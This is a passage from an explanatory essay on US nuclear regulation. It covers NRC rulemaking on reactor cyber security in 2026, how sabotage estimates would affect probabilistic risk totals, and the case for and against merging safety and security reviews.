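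Recent rulemaking has kept the division. Part 53, the NRC's new licensing framework for advanced reactors, became final in March 2026. According to the NRC, it requires a plant's security programs to include a cyber security program, under either section 73.54 or the new section 73.110. In June, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing many prescriptive security rules, including some on cyber security, with performance-based ones. A separate proposal covers reactor licensing, as Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

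The security changes were not yet in force in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 28 October 2026) described a rule on the use of government test data as the first major reactor change to become final under the executive order behind this program.

The NRC estimates that the security proposal would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the proposal would let owners dramatically weaken their protection against attack. If owners have to demonstrate performance instead of following detailed instructions, conditional calculations like Park and Lee's and the assumptions behind them could become more important.

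### Whether to join the two reviews

The best reason to combine the safety and security reviews is that both can miss the same weakness. A safety reviewer may accept a backup because its software differs from the main system's, and a security reviewer may find that both systems have the required controls, without either reviewer checking whether one workstation can reprogram both systems.

Eggers also argues that engineers tend to consider cyber risks only after they have designed a digital system, which makes protection more expensive and less effective. When researchers applied cyber risk analysis to the design of a hydrogen plant connected to a reactor, they recommended changes to the process as well as to its controls. Removing an unnecessary wireless link or shared server is easy during design but may be expensive once the plant is built. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement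 on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* similarly urges the NRC to check that the wider set of proposed rules works together as a coherent system.

The NRC has said that bringing cyber security into the design and licensing review of safety systems is "challenging" for both its staff and plant owners. One reason it gives is that the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71 do not follow the order of a system's life cycle, whereas the 2006 guide did. This mismatch is inconvenient, but the NRC could fix it by rearranging the controls.

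Adding sabotage to the PRA total is harder to defend. If the worst attack in Park and Lee's analysis happened once in a thousand reactor-years, it would add 0.00017 per year to core damage frequency, more than four times the total that Ayoub's team calculated for its generic Westinghouse reactor. If it happened once in ten million reactor-years, it would add less than a two-thousandth of that total. No evidence shows which frequency is more realistic. An analyst who assumed the higher one would get a total that depended mainly on a guess, while one who assumed the lower would appear to have accounted for sabotage when the guess had made its contribution negligible.

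Secrecy is another obstacle. Safety analysis improves when outsiders can examine the data, as the dispute over causal alpha factors shows, but an owner cannot publish a list of the plant's weakest access points. Security reviews also need to be faster, because newly discovered software flaws may require changes to the plant's protection within days, whereas a design approved for safety can stay the same for years.

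These objections apply to a single risk figure or a single public review. Safety and security reviewers could still share the fault trees, the inventory of digital equipment and the list of coupling factors. For example, safety reviewers could tell security reviewers which backups they have relied on, and the security reviewers could check whether an attacker could reach any of those backups from the same access point as the main system.
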